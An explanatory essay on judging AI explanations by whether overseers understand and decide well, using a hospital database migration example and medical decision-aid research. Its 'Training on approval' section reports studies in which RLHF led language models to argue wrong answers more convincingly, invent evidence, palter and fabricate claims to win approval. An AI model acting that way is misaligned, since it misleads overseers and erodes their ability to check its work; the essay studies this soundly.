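# Judging AI explanations by the decisions they produce

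## What does it mean to judge an explanation by the decision it produces?

Many AI systems now propose actions that a person must approve, reject or change. This person, the overseer, seldom has time to redo the system's work, so they rely largely on an explanation, often written by the AI itself, of why it recommends the action and what may follow. Judging an explanation by the decision it produces means checking whether the overseer knew what was at stake and chose in line with what matters to the people affected. Other evaluations ask overseers how much they like or trust the explanation, or count how often they accept the proposal. Researchers who study how patients choose medical treatments have for decades judged information by the resulting decisions, and they have the most developed measures for doing so.

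To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a hospital must migrate its patient database to a new system. An AI agent proposes migrating everything tonight, with a 2% chance of losing a day's records. Migrating in stages over two weeks would reduce that chance to 0.1%, but staff would have to work with the old and new systems side by side during that time. An overseer must choose between the two plans after reading the agent's explanation.

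An evaluator could then measure at least four things: whether the overseer rates the explanation as clear, satisfying or trustworthy, whether they approve the proposal, whether they understand the choice, and whether they choose well, given the risks and what the hospital cares about. A few factual questions would test understanding, such as how likely the loss is tonight and how likely it would be under the staged plan.

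An explanation can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose the overseer reads that the migration tool is a standard one, that a backup will run first and that finishing tonight spares the wards two weeks of double work. All of that could be true. The overseer likes the explanation and approves the plan, but when asked about the risk, guesses one in a thousand, which is the figure for the plan they turned down. If the wards most fear losing a day of medication records, the explanation has done well on liking and approval and badly on everything else. A dull table of the two percentages might do badly on liking and approval but well on the rest.

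Approval was not necessarily the wrong answer. Going tonight adds 1.9 percentage points to the risk of a lost day and saves two weeks of double work. For an overseer who simply weighs expected losses, tonight is the better choice if a lost day would be less than about 53 times as bad as those two weeks (1 divided by 0.019). One hospital might reasonably put that ratio at ten and another at five hundred, so the same explanation, understood in the same way, should lead them to opposite decisions. We therefore cannot tell whether a high approval rate is good or bad without knowing what the overseers understood and what they were trying to protect.

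### Good decisions that turn out badly

Waiting to see whether the records survive is a poor way to judge the overseer's decision, because they will probably survive even if the decision was bad. If an overseer fails to notice a 2% risk of loss that the hospital would have found unacceptable, the records will still survive 98 times out of 100. If fifty such hospitals took the same risk, there would be a 36% chance that none of them lost anything. Conversely, about one in a thousand careful, staged migrations will end in a loss for which nobody deserves blame.

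Decision analysts regard this as elementary. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision made under uncertainty "is therefore a bet" and should be judged by the stakes and the odds. Most people do not judge decisions that way. Baron and Hershey gave twenty students short medical cases, including one about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Although the physician knew the same things in both versions of the case, the average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

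Twenty students is a small sample, and because each saw both versions of a case, many remembered their first rating and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. They found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the physician or the patient had made the decision. Even participants who said that the outcome should not count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success. An evaluator who knows the outcome when grading an overseer will probably also give a higher grade after a success.

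Baron and Hershey still accept outcomes as evidence when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, and when a run of similar decisions can correct the judge's beliefs about the odds. The second exception matters here because the 2% figure came from the agent. If ten of fifty overnight migrations lost data, it would be sensible to conclude that the figure was wrong and that any explanation relying on it had misinformed its readers. A single outcome, however, is very weak evidence of whether the overseer decided well.

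Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, use the same argument about bets to explain why they do not judge medical decisions by patients' later health. They also argue that grading by outcomes needs one standard for everybody, such as that a longer life is always better, and patients do not share one. Some people decline chemotherapy because avoiding severe side effects now matters more to them than a modest gain in survival, and a scale that counts only months of life would rate their decision a mistake.

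### Decision aids and decision quality

Medicine came to this problem when the physician John Wennberg found that treatment rates varied between places in ways that differences in disease could not explain. According to *Dual equipoise shared decision making*, Wennberg proposed separating effective care from preference-sensitive care. In effective care, the evidence is strong and every suitable patient should get the treatment. In preference-sensitive care, there are two or more valid options, and the best one depends on how the patient values the benefits and risks.

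Surgery for an enlarged prostate was the original case. According to *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*, regional rates of the operation in the United States in the early 1980s followed what local urologists believed about it, and patients usually did what their urologist recommended. Later studies showed that surgery made urination easier and less frequent but caused incontinence and sexual problems far more often than doctors had realised. On average, patients' own preferences would have led to fewer operations than surgeons were performing. Nearly all those patients had accepted their urologist's recommendation, so their agreement could not have revealed this mismatch.

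Doctors also could not rely on guessing what patients wanted. The Health Decision Sciences Center at Massachusetts General Hospital asked patients and clinicians to pick the three goals that mattered most in a given decision. The center's *Decision Quality* reports that for breast cancer surgery, 71% of clinicians put keeping the breast among the top three, compared with 7% of patients. In *Patients’ preferences matter*, Mulley calls such errors "the silent misdiagnosis" because doctors rarely find out they have made them.

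The patient decision aid is a response to this. It is a pamphlet, video or website that states the decision the patient faces, sets out the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient work out which of those matter most. *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* (Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues, 2013) states that decision aids do not advise people to choose one option over another, and that they prepare patients for a conversation with a clinician without replacing it. The agent's explanation in the database case differs because it accompanies a proposal. A decision aid for the same choice would give the staged plan as much space as the overnight one.

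By 2003 hundreds of decision aids were in use or in preparation, and patients had no easy way to tell a reliable one from a bad one. That September, researchers and practitioners meeting in Swansea set up the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration, or IPDAS, to write criteria. More than a hundred people from 14 countries (patients, practitioners, developers, researchers and policy makers) voted on a first checklist, which had 74 items. The later version has 44. Six define what counts as a decision aid, ten are for certification (four of these apply only to screening decisions), and 28 describe quality beyond that minimum. People voting on the later version had to consider how much harmful bias a missing item could introduce into a patient's decision.

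*Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* applied the criteria to nine aids for stroke treatment, and only three met all six defining items. But most of the criteria concern the aid as a document. One could check the agent's explanation in the same way, by looking for both percentages and a fair description of the staged plan, and still not know whether anyone who read it made a better decision.

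To judge an explanation by the decision it produces, researchers needed a definition of a good decision. Sepucha and colleagues define decision quality by how well informed the patient is and how closely the treatment fits what that patient wants from it. Sepucha and Fowler (2013), in *Measuring Decision Quality*, give an older wording, from 2004, that refers to the "considered preferences" of well-informed patients. "Considered" rules out preferences that the person would drop after learning the facts. An overseer usually chooses on behalf of others, so for the database case decision quality becomes the extent to which the overseer's choice is informed and matches those people's considered preferences.

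A good decision has to be both informed and consistent with the hospital's values. In a hospital that dreads losing records, an overseer who picks the staged plan by tossing a coin has matched those values without being informed. Another overseer who can recite both percentages, but approves the overnight migration because a manager wants it finished, is informed and still makes a poor choice.

Sepucha and colleagues also distinguish decision quality from the quality of the decision-making process, which includes whether patients recognised that there was a decision to make, felt informed, felt clear about their goals and took part. For AI explanations, the distinction between feeling informed and being informed matters most. A patient's own report is enough to measure feeling informed, which is part of the process, but only factual questions can measure whether the patient was informed,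 which is part of decision quality.

Three kinds of measure follow from these definitions. A knowledge test consists of factual questions about the options, benefits, harms and uncertainty of one specific decision. A measure of values concordance compares what a person says matters to them with the option they chose. The Decisional Conflict Scale records how uncertain people feel about which option to choose, and whether they feel uninformed, unclear about their values or unsupported. It therefore measures the process of deciding, and a low score does not prove that the decision was good.

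Some choices can be judged more simply. Where a treatment has a large, well-proven benefit and little harm, Sepucha and Fowler would just count how many eligible patients receive it. Overseers face similar decisions. If the agent proposed to erase the only backup before migrating, no plausible set of values would favour allowing it, so the share of overseers who refused would be a sufficient measure.

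### What the trials of decision aids found

There is an unusually large body of evidence that decision aids work. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions, from heart treatment to cancer screening. It is a Cochrane review, part of a series of systematic reviews of health evidence that follow a common method, and covers trials up to March 2022. The Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario later set out the results group by group for a nursing guideline in its *Evidence Profile Q1*. The table combines the two sources.

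| Outcome | Usual care | Decision aid | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score (0–100) | 58.6 | 70.9 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 |
| Accurate perception of risks | 24% | 46% | risk ratio 1.94 (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 |
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 28% | 45% | risk ratio 1.75 (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed (0–100) | 31.6 | 20.9 | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 |
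| Feeling unclear about values (0–100) | 28.8 | 19.9 | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 |
| Satisfaction with the process (0–100) | 76.4 | 79.4 | 3.3 points higher (1.2 to 5.5) | 12 |

A risk ratio is the proportion of people with some result, good or bad, in one group divided by the proportion in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.75 means that people with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values. (The raw percentages in the table give about 1.6, because the reviewers weighted the trials instead of pooling all the patients.) RNAO puts the absolute gain at about 20 more people in every 100. That is a big improvement, although more than half of the people with an aid still did not make such a choice.

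Decision aids raised knowledge by 11.9 points and satisfaction by 3.3. The two scales are not really comparable, and patients under usual care were already fairly satisfied, which left less room to improve. But most patients under usual care were also wrong about their risks, and decision aids nearly doubled the share who had an accurate idea of them. Someone who had tested the aids by satisfaction alone would have missed this and concluded that they made little difference.

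Regret, which the trials measured later, did not differ between the groups. Consultations ran only about a minute and a half longer when clinician and patient used the aid together.

Stacey and colleagues rate the evidence on knowledge and risk perception as high-certainty, but the evidence on values-congruent choice, the result closest to decision quality, as only moderate-certainty. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a summary for general readers, attributes the lower rating to the small number of trials, since only 21 of the 209 contributed to this result. RNAO adds that the pattern of results suggested publication bias, meaning that trials with disappointing results may never have been published. The size of the effect also varied widely between trials, but its direction was generally the same, and the effect remained when the reviewers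 excluded the three trials at high risk of bias.

So few trials contributed because few researchers measure whether choices fit values. In *Are We Improving?*, Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues (2021) looked at 49 of the newer trials and found that 73% had tested knowledge and 24% had checked whether choices fitted values. Even in the field that invented the idea of decision quality, most trials have measured only whether choices were informed, which is half of it.

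These gains are all relative to usual care, which is easy to improve on. The reviewers' definition of usual care included general information, a summary of clinical guidelines, a leaflet on an unrelated topic, or nothing. The equivalent in the database case would be to compare overseers who read the agent's explanation with overseers who saw only a request to approve. Overseers could decide much better with the explanation than with the bare request, and still decide worse than they would with two lines stating that the risk is 2% tonight and 0.1% over two weeks.

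## Why is approval a poor measure of an explanation?

Asking overseers is the easiest way to find out whether an explanation has informed them, because the evaluator doesn't have to write factual questions for every decision. But it relies on people knowing how much they know, and there is good reason to doubt that they do when the decision is medical.

*How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (2010) reports the results of DECISIONS, a national telephone survey of 2,575 American adults aged 40 or older, conducted between November 2006 and May 2007. Each participant had made one of nine common decisions about medication, cancer screening or elective surgery in the previous two years. They rated how informed they felt about the decision from 0 to 10 (extremely well informed) and answered factual questions about it. Of the participants, 36% rated themselves 10, and another 30% rated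 themselves 8 or 9.

People who knew more were no more likely to give themselves a 10, meaning that they felt extremely well informed (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.42). An odds ratio of 1 means that the odds of feeling this way don't change with knowledge, and a ratio above 1 means that they rise with it. The pattern may depend on the kind of decision. People who knew more seemed more likely to feel extremely well informed about surgery (odds ratio 3.07, interval 0.90 to 10.54) and less likely to feel so about cancer screening (0.58, 0.33 to 1.02), while for medication there was no relation (0.99, 0.54 to 1.83). These differences are only suggestive, because the intervals are wide and all include 1.

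By contrast, patients who trusted their doctor more were more likely to feel extremely well informed about all three kinds of decision. For medication and screening, so were patients with less education and those with lower incomes. A patient's rating of 10 may therefore have reflected their relationship with the doctor more than their grasp of the facts. An overseer who has worked happily with an AI agent for months might likewise report feeling informed, regardless of what was in the latest explanation.

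The survey's main weakness is recall bias, because some people answered almost two years after they decided. A patient who knew the facts at the time but later forgot them would score badly, while correctly remembering that they had felt informed. This could hide a real relation between feeling informed and knowing the facts at the time of the decision. Overseers questioned straight after approving a proposal might judge their own knowledge better, but an evaluator would have to show this before relying on their judgment.

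### How people rate AI explanations

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined two shortcuts for evaluating AI explanations that were common at the time. One was to ask people how much they trusted or preferred an explanation. The other was a proxy task, in which people use the explanation to predict what the AI will decide, without making a decision of their own.

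Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, a simulated AI judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage, and it was right 75% of the time. For half the meals, the AI explained its judgment by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. For the other half, it showed four plates it considered similar. In one error, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

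People trusted and preferred the similar plates when they had to predict the AI's answer, but the ingredient lists when they had to judge the fat content themselves. In the second task, they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates, so an evaluator who went by ratings would have picked the explanation that was worse for catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues distrust proxy tasks because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it.

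The AI was simulated and little depended on the answers, but more recent experiments have found the same gap between ratings and performance. Some used placebic explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had people practise chess puzzles with an AI assistant that recommended the right move when they chose a wrong one. Some people also read a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and others an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Those who read informative explanations did better on later puzzles without help, but the two groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly.

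The same researchers then ran a stricter test in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). They asked 189 Americans, in three groups of 63, to choose when imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. After each practice question, everyone saw the best age. One group saw nothing else, another also read placebic text (filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run"), and the third also read a reason (this person will live long, so filing later will raise their monthly payments).

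On the test that followed, people who had read reasons were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for those with no explanation. The difference between reasons and placebic text was statistically significant. The difference between reasons and no explanation was significant for the bonuses people earned but not for the average error. Yet the two groups that had read explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, even though the placebic text had taught people nothing.

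Some of the ratings were more informative. People who agreed that the explanations had helped them understand, or that the practice had prepared them well, tended to make smaller errors (correlations of −0.32 and −0.39), while satisfaction with the agent was nearly unrelated to error (−0.07). However, participants saw their error after every test question, before they filled in the survey, so they may have given higher ratings because they knew they had done well. An overseer who has just approved a migration doesn't get that feedback, so asking overseers about specific benefits instead of general liking may not be more informative.

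Placebic text does not always please people. Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it raised trust when people thought it came from a human, but not when they thought it came from a machine. Their own study tested only restatements of known facts, on people new to the subject, and they wrote all the explanations themselves.

Trust ratings can also differ from what people approve. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them an AI's predictions, which were right only half the time. Half the participants also read plausible explanations, written by ChatGPT, that had nothing to do with how the predictions were made. They followed the AI less often than the other participants and were more critical of its performance, but said they trusted it more.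 Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to use trust ratings to predict what overseers will approve.

Despite these results, some researchers still measure only what people say about an explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind experts use to see what drove a model's prediction, with and without a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Participants did not have to answer a factual question or spot a bad prediction. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation may have made people feel they understood more than they did, and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection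 tasks for high-stakes uses.

The researchers instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any improvements in accuracy and to end by saying how the chart helps its users. For a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, it wrote that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That sentence could make a reader trust the prediction more without making them any better at reading the heatmap. Perceived understanding also rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points.

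*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) also relies on self-reported trust, and describes its results as exploratory. Other researchers measure more than trust. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, and note that most papers focus on understanding, trust and performance.

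### Training on approval

An evaluator who relies on people's approval may pick the wrong explanation from those available. If developers also train a model on that approval, they can change the kind of explanation it writes.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, developers train a "reward model" to predict those ratings, and they then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Suppose that a model's answers are correct with probability *c*, and that people approve correct answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. Then

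approval rate = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*.

Training can raise the approval rate by making more answers correct (a higher *c*) or by making wrong answers more convincing (a higher *b*). For example, if *c* is 50%, *a* is 80% and *b* is 40%, people approve 60% of answers. If *b* then rises to 65%, approval rises to 72.5%, although the model is no more accurate. With *b* still at 40%, the model would have to get about 81% of its answers right to reach the same approval rate. The approval rate does not distinguish between the two kinds of change, so training will tend towards whichever is easier.

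*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, while accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. In a programming task, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

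The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. One evaluator, persuaded by made-up figures, wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests evaluators wrote.

Later work has made this result look less general. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model had been learning from passages cut to about a tenth of their average length. They estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, and also switched to a newer language model that reasoned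 step by step, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because real evaluators cannot read everything either. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

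Both sides' results suggest that it matters a great deal whether the person or model giving approval can check the answer. The hospital's overseer, with a few minutes to spare and no record of how often such migrations fail, resembles a reward model that has not seen the passage, so their approval would be a poor training signal. An overseer who could compare the explanation with the failure record would be a better judge, and training on their approval would reward the model more for being right.

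*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of responses that received the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%, but also increased four kinds of misleading language. These include unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. The invented explanation of the overnight migration, which mentions a standard tool and a backup, would be paltering if the agent left out the 2% risk in order to mislead.

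*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model was rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs. With stubborn listeners, the model went from fabricating about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Few developers would use such a reward on purpose, but an agent rewarded whenever a reluctant overseer approves would be in a similar position.

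### When candour lowers trust

The agent could serve the hospital better by stating the 2% risk plainly, but its ratings might fall. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people learn about the risks of using language models for health information. Of their 500 American participants, 116 saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad answer. Everyone then viewed the same five conversations with a chatbot.

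Average trust in language models was 3.13 out of 5 with the notice alone and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

The researchers also asked how comfortable people would be using a language model for each of five tasks, compared with an ordinary web search. The cards significantly reduced this relative trust for two tasks, medical questions and help with living with a condition or impairment. It fell by a similar amount for mental health support, but that drop was not quite significant. It changed little for advice on healthy living or for emotional companionship, where people preferred the chatbot to a search whether or not they had read the cards.

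The bare notice produced more trust than the cards, so it would have been the better choice if the aim were to maximise trust. But the lower trust was probably closer to what language models deserve. Among people who saw only the notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most confident about when to rely on them. The cards brought the trust of the least knowledgeable people closer to that of people who knew more.

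Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people relied on the chatbot at the right times, so this does not show that the cards led to better decisions. People's confidence in deciding when to rely on it was no higher with the cards (3.85 on average) than without them (3.97), and the difference could easily be chance. Some readers also misunderstood the examples. One concluded from an example about privacy that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. A drop in trust ratings can therefore mean either that people understood a risk or that they misunderstood it.

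The cards were about language models in general, so the experiment does not show that admitting a risk in a particular proposal would lower an overseer's ratings. If admitting a risk does lower ratings, RLHF would make matters worse, because a model trained on those ratings would learn to leave the risk out.

### What ratings are good for

An overseer can rate the clarity of an explanation in a few seconds, and an evaluator can ask the same question about every proposal, whereas a knowledge test needs new questions with agreed answers for each decision. Ratings also reveal explanations that people cannot use. Truss and colleagues asked people how well they felt they understood each of seven charts without help. The lowest-rated chart, at 3.11 out of 5, uses the position and colour of its dots to show the importance, direction, size and density of many effects. A developer could reasonably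 start redesigning that chart without first running a knowledge test.

Approval still matters, because even an accurate explanation does little good if overseers stop reading it out of tedium or distrust the agent so much that they reject sound proposals. Buçinca and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of ratings, grant that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI's explanations at all.

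A low rating is worth investigating, as long as the evaluator finds out whether people disliked how the explanation was written or what it told them. A high rating is less useful because people may give one to an explanation that taught them nothing. Ratings from experts in the task may deserve more weight, since Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that subjective measures work better when experts provide them.

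Ratings are a legitimate measure of how hard people found the text to follow, how much they trust the system, and whether they felt informed. Approval shows what overseers did. It can also be used to assess the explanation if the evaluator knows independently which proposals deserved approval. The evaluator knows this for the plan to erase the only backup, but not for the overnight migration.

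## How can one test what an overseer has understood?

An evaluator can test what an overseer has understood about a proposal by asking factual questions and marking the answers. The hard part is choosing questions that matter to the decision and have agreed answers. Medical researchers have a procedure for choosing them, and most of it would work equally well for a database.

Sepucha and Fowler describe how they and their colleagues wrote knowledge tests for fourteen medical decisions. They first listed facts that might matter, drawing on the clinical evidence and the accounts of former patients. Recent patients and a mixed group of clinicians then rated how accurate and important each fact was, and pointed out anything missing. For arthritis of the hip and knee, 88 patients and 51 clinicians did this. Survey specialists turned the key facts into questions, and an interviewer watched ten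 patients answer them and asked what they thought each question meant. The researchers reworded the questions where necessary, then tried the test on a larger group.

The facts come from five domains:

- the condition, including what happens without treatment
- the choices, and what each involves
- the benefits of each choice
- the harms of each choice, and how likely they are
- the decision situation, such as how urgent the decision is and how strong the evidence is

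One question in the knee test asks how many of 100 people will have a serious complication within three months of surgery. Patients can choose 1, 5, 15, 25 or "I am not sure", and the correct answer is 5. Another question asks patients to tick the possible complications in a list of four items. The list includes migraine, which is not a complication of the surgery, so a patient who ticks everything does not get full marks.

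The score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, times 100. A question with several parts counts as one. Blank answers and "I am not sure" count as wrong. Patients who leave more than half the test blank get no score, because Sepucha and Fowler think these patients are more likely to be objecting to the survey than to know nothing.

An evaluator who adapts this procedure for overseers should take the facts to be tested from the evidence rather than from the AI's explanation. If the explanation leaves out the 2% risk and the questions cover only what it contains, an overseer could answer them all correctly without having heard of the risk.

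### Checking the test itself

People who design questionnaires often check internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to different items go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a test of *k* items,

alpha = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

This makes sense for a questionnaire about anxiety, where every item should reflect the same underlying state. But a patient may know how long recovery takes without knowing how often knees get infected. If knowledge of each fact were unrelated to knowledge of the others, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances and alpha would be zero, even if every question were excellent. Asking about the same fact in five different ways could also produce a high alpha, but it would make the test worse.

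Comparing groups that ought to differ in knowledge is more informative. In *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011) gave the arthritis test to 382 patients and 45 clinicians. The clinicians averaged 78% and the patients 61%. In a separate randomised trial with 127 patients, those who received a decision aid averaged 68%, and those who received only the hospital's standard booklet averaged 54%. The researchers dropped a question about the usefulness of imaging because only 43% of clinicians answered it correctly. Patients who retook the test four to six weeks later got similar scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

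For the database test, an evaluator could compare engineers who have run such migrations with administrators who have not, but the engineers would probably do better on almost any database question. A stricter check would be to give a random half of the overseers the record of past failures and see whether that half scores higher than the rest.

Even the clinicians fell well short of 100%, so requiring a perfect score would be unreasonable. Sepucha and colleagues suggest 68%, the average with the decision aid, as a target for calling patients informed. But this target is based on scores with one decision aid rather than on what patients need to know to make the decision, and a patient could reach it without knowing the risk of a serious complication.

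The total score can also hide a harm. One question in the trial asked whether long use of over-the-counter painkillers can cause a blood clot in the leg, and the researchers counted "no" as correct. More patients answered correctly with the decision aid than without it (52% compared with 44%), but more also wrongly answered "yes" (30% compared with 17%), because fewer said they were not sure. With only about sixty people in each group, this could be chance. Still, a score that treats "not sure" as wrong would show only the improvement. An overseer who knows they are unsure can ask a question before approving the plan, but one who is confidently wrong has no reason to.

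### A test for the database migration

To write questions in all five domains, we need two more invented facts about the hospital. The old system will stop receiving security updates in three months. The 2% figure comes from migrations of fairly recent records, so nobody knows how often the tool fails on records as old as some of this hospital's. The table shows a possible test, with the answers of two imagined overseers. Each question would offer several answers, plus "I am not sure".

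| Question | Domain | Correct answer | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if the hospital keeps the old system? | Condition | Security updates end in three months | Correct | "I am not sure" |
| How long would the staged plan take? | Choices | Two weeks | Correct | "I am not sure" |
| How does the staged plan compare with migrating tonight? | Benefits and harms (tradeoff) | Less risk to the records, more work for staff | "Same risk, more work" | Correct |
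| If 1,000 hospitals migrated this way tonight, about how many would lose a day's records? | Harms (probability) | 20 | "1" | Correct |
| How often does the tool fail on records as old as this hospital's oldest? | Decision situation (what is not known) | Nobody has measured this | Correct | Correct |
| **Score** | | | **60%** | **60%** |

Both overseers score 60%, but only B knows enough to decide. A believes the staged plan adds two weeks of work and no safety, so A would sensibly reject it. B is missing two facts that anybody at the hospital could quickly supply. The evaluator should therefore report the tradeoff and probability questions separately, or require correct answers to both. The experts' importance ratings could help to choose such essential questions. In the arthritis study, 92% of clinicians thought it essential for patients to know the likelihood of serious complications,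 but only 50% thought so about the side effects of medicines.

The last question must offer "nobody has measured this" and "I am not sure" as separate options. An overseer who chooses the first knows something about the evidence, while one who chooses the second may not know whether a figure exists.

A test of understanding may need only five questions. In the two studies, scores on a five-question version of the arthritis test correlated at 0.92 and 0.95 with scores on the full version. The full questionnaire, which also asked about patients' goals, took only four and a half minutes on average.

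### Asking for a probability

A multiple-choice question shows whether an overseer picks the right figure from a list, but not how uncertain they are. To learn that, an evaluator can ask for a probability and grade the answer with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they really believe.

The best-known example is the Brier score. If an overseer gives an event a probability *p*, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An overseer who says there is a 70% chance that the migration will finish by 6 a.m. scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

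To see why the rule is proper, suppose that the overseer believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. Their expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The overseer's report affects only (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so they cannot expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. If the evaluator instead used the plain distance between *p* and *o*, an overseer who believed 70% would do best by reporting 100%.

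Brier scores work less well for the most important risk here, losing a day of records, because it is rare. If the records survive, an overseer who said 0.1% scores 0.000001, which is better than the 0.0004 of an overseer who correctly said 2%. The better-informed overseer would score better over many migrations, but the difference would take roughly 900 migrations to reach two standard errors. For rare harms, comparing the overseer's answer directly with the best available estimate is more practical. The evaluator can see before any migration that 0.1% is too low by a factor of twenty, but only if someone has a trustworthy estimate.

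The Brier score could also help with the problem of "not sure". If overseers give a probability that each of their answers is correct, someone who is 90% sure of a wrong answer scores 0.81, while someone who is 50% sure of it scores 0.25.

### What the explanation leaves out

People sometimes come away from an explanation believing things that were not in it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of simple models that use up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone is at high risk of a chronic disease. All the explanations were accurate, so any mistakes came from how people read them.

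Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall
- a plot of how one person's prediction would change if two of their measurements changed
- a counterfactual, which is a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. For the plot of glucose and BMI, the other statement was that these two measurements influenced the person's result most. Readers can't tell from the plot whether this is true, because the other five measurements do not vary in it.

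When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of people judged the statement correctly for the plot, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They were much worse at recognising when the answer was missing. They did best with the counterfactual, where 39% correctly chose "cannot infer", compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. For the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly gave a definite answer were significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer".

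Xuan and colleagues conclude that the most comprehensible explanations are also the most misleading. People found the plot and the bar chart easiest to understand, and over-read both more often than the counterfactual. The full model fits this pattern less well. It was the hardest to understand, yet people also over-read it more often than the counterfactual, and its rate of over-reading did not differ significantly from that of the plot or the bar chart in the main analysis. The study also tested over-reading with only one statement per explanation, so some statements may have been more tempting than others.

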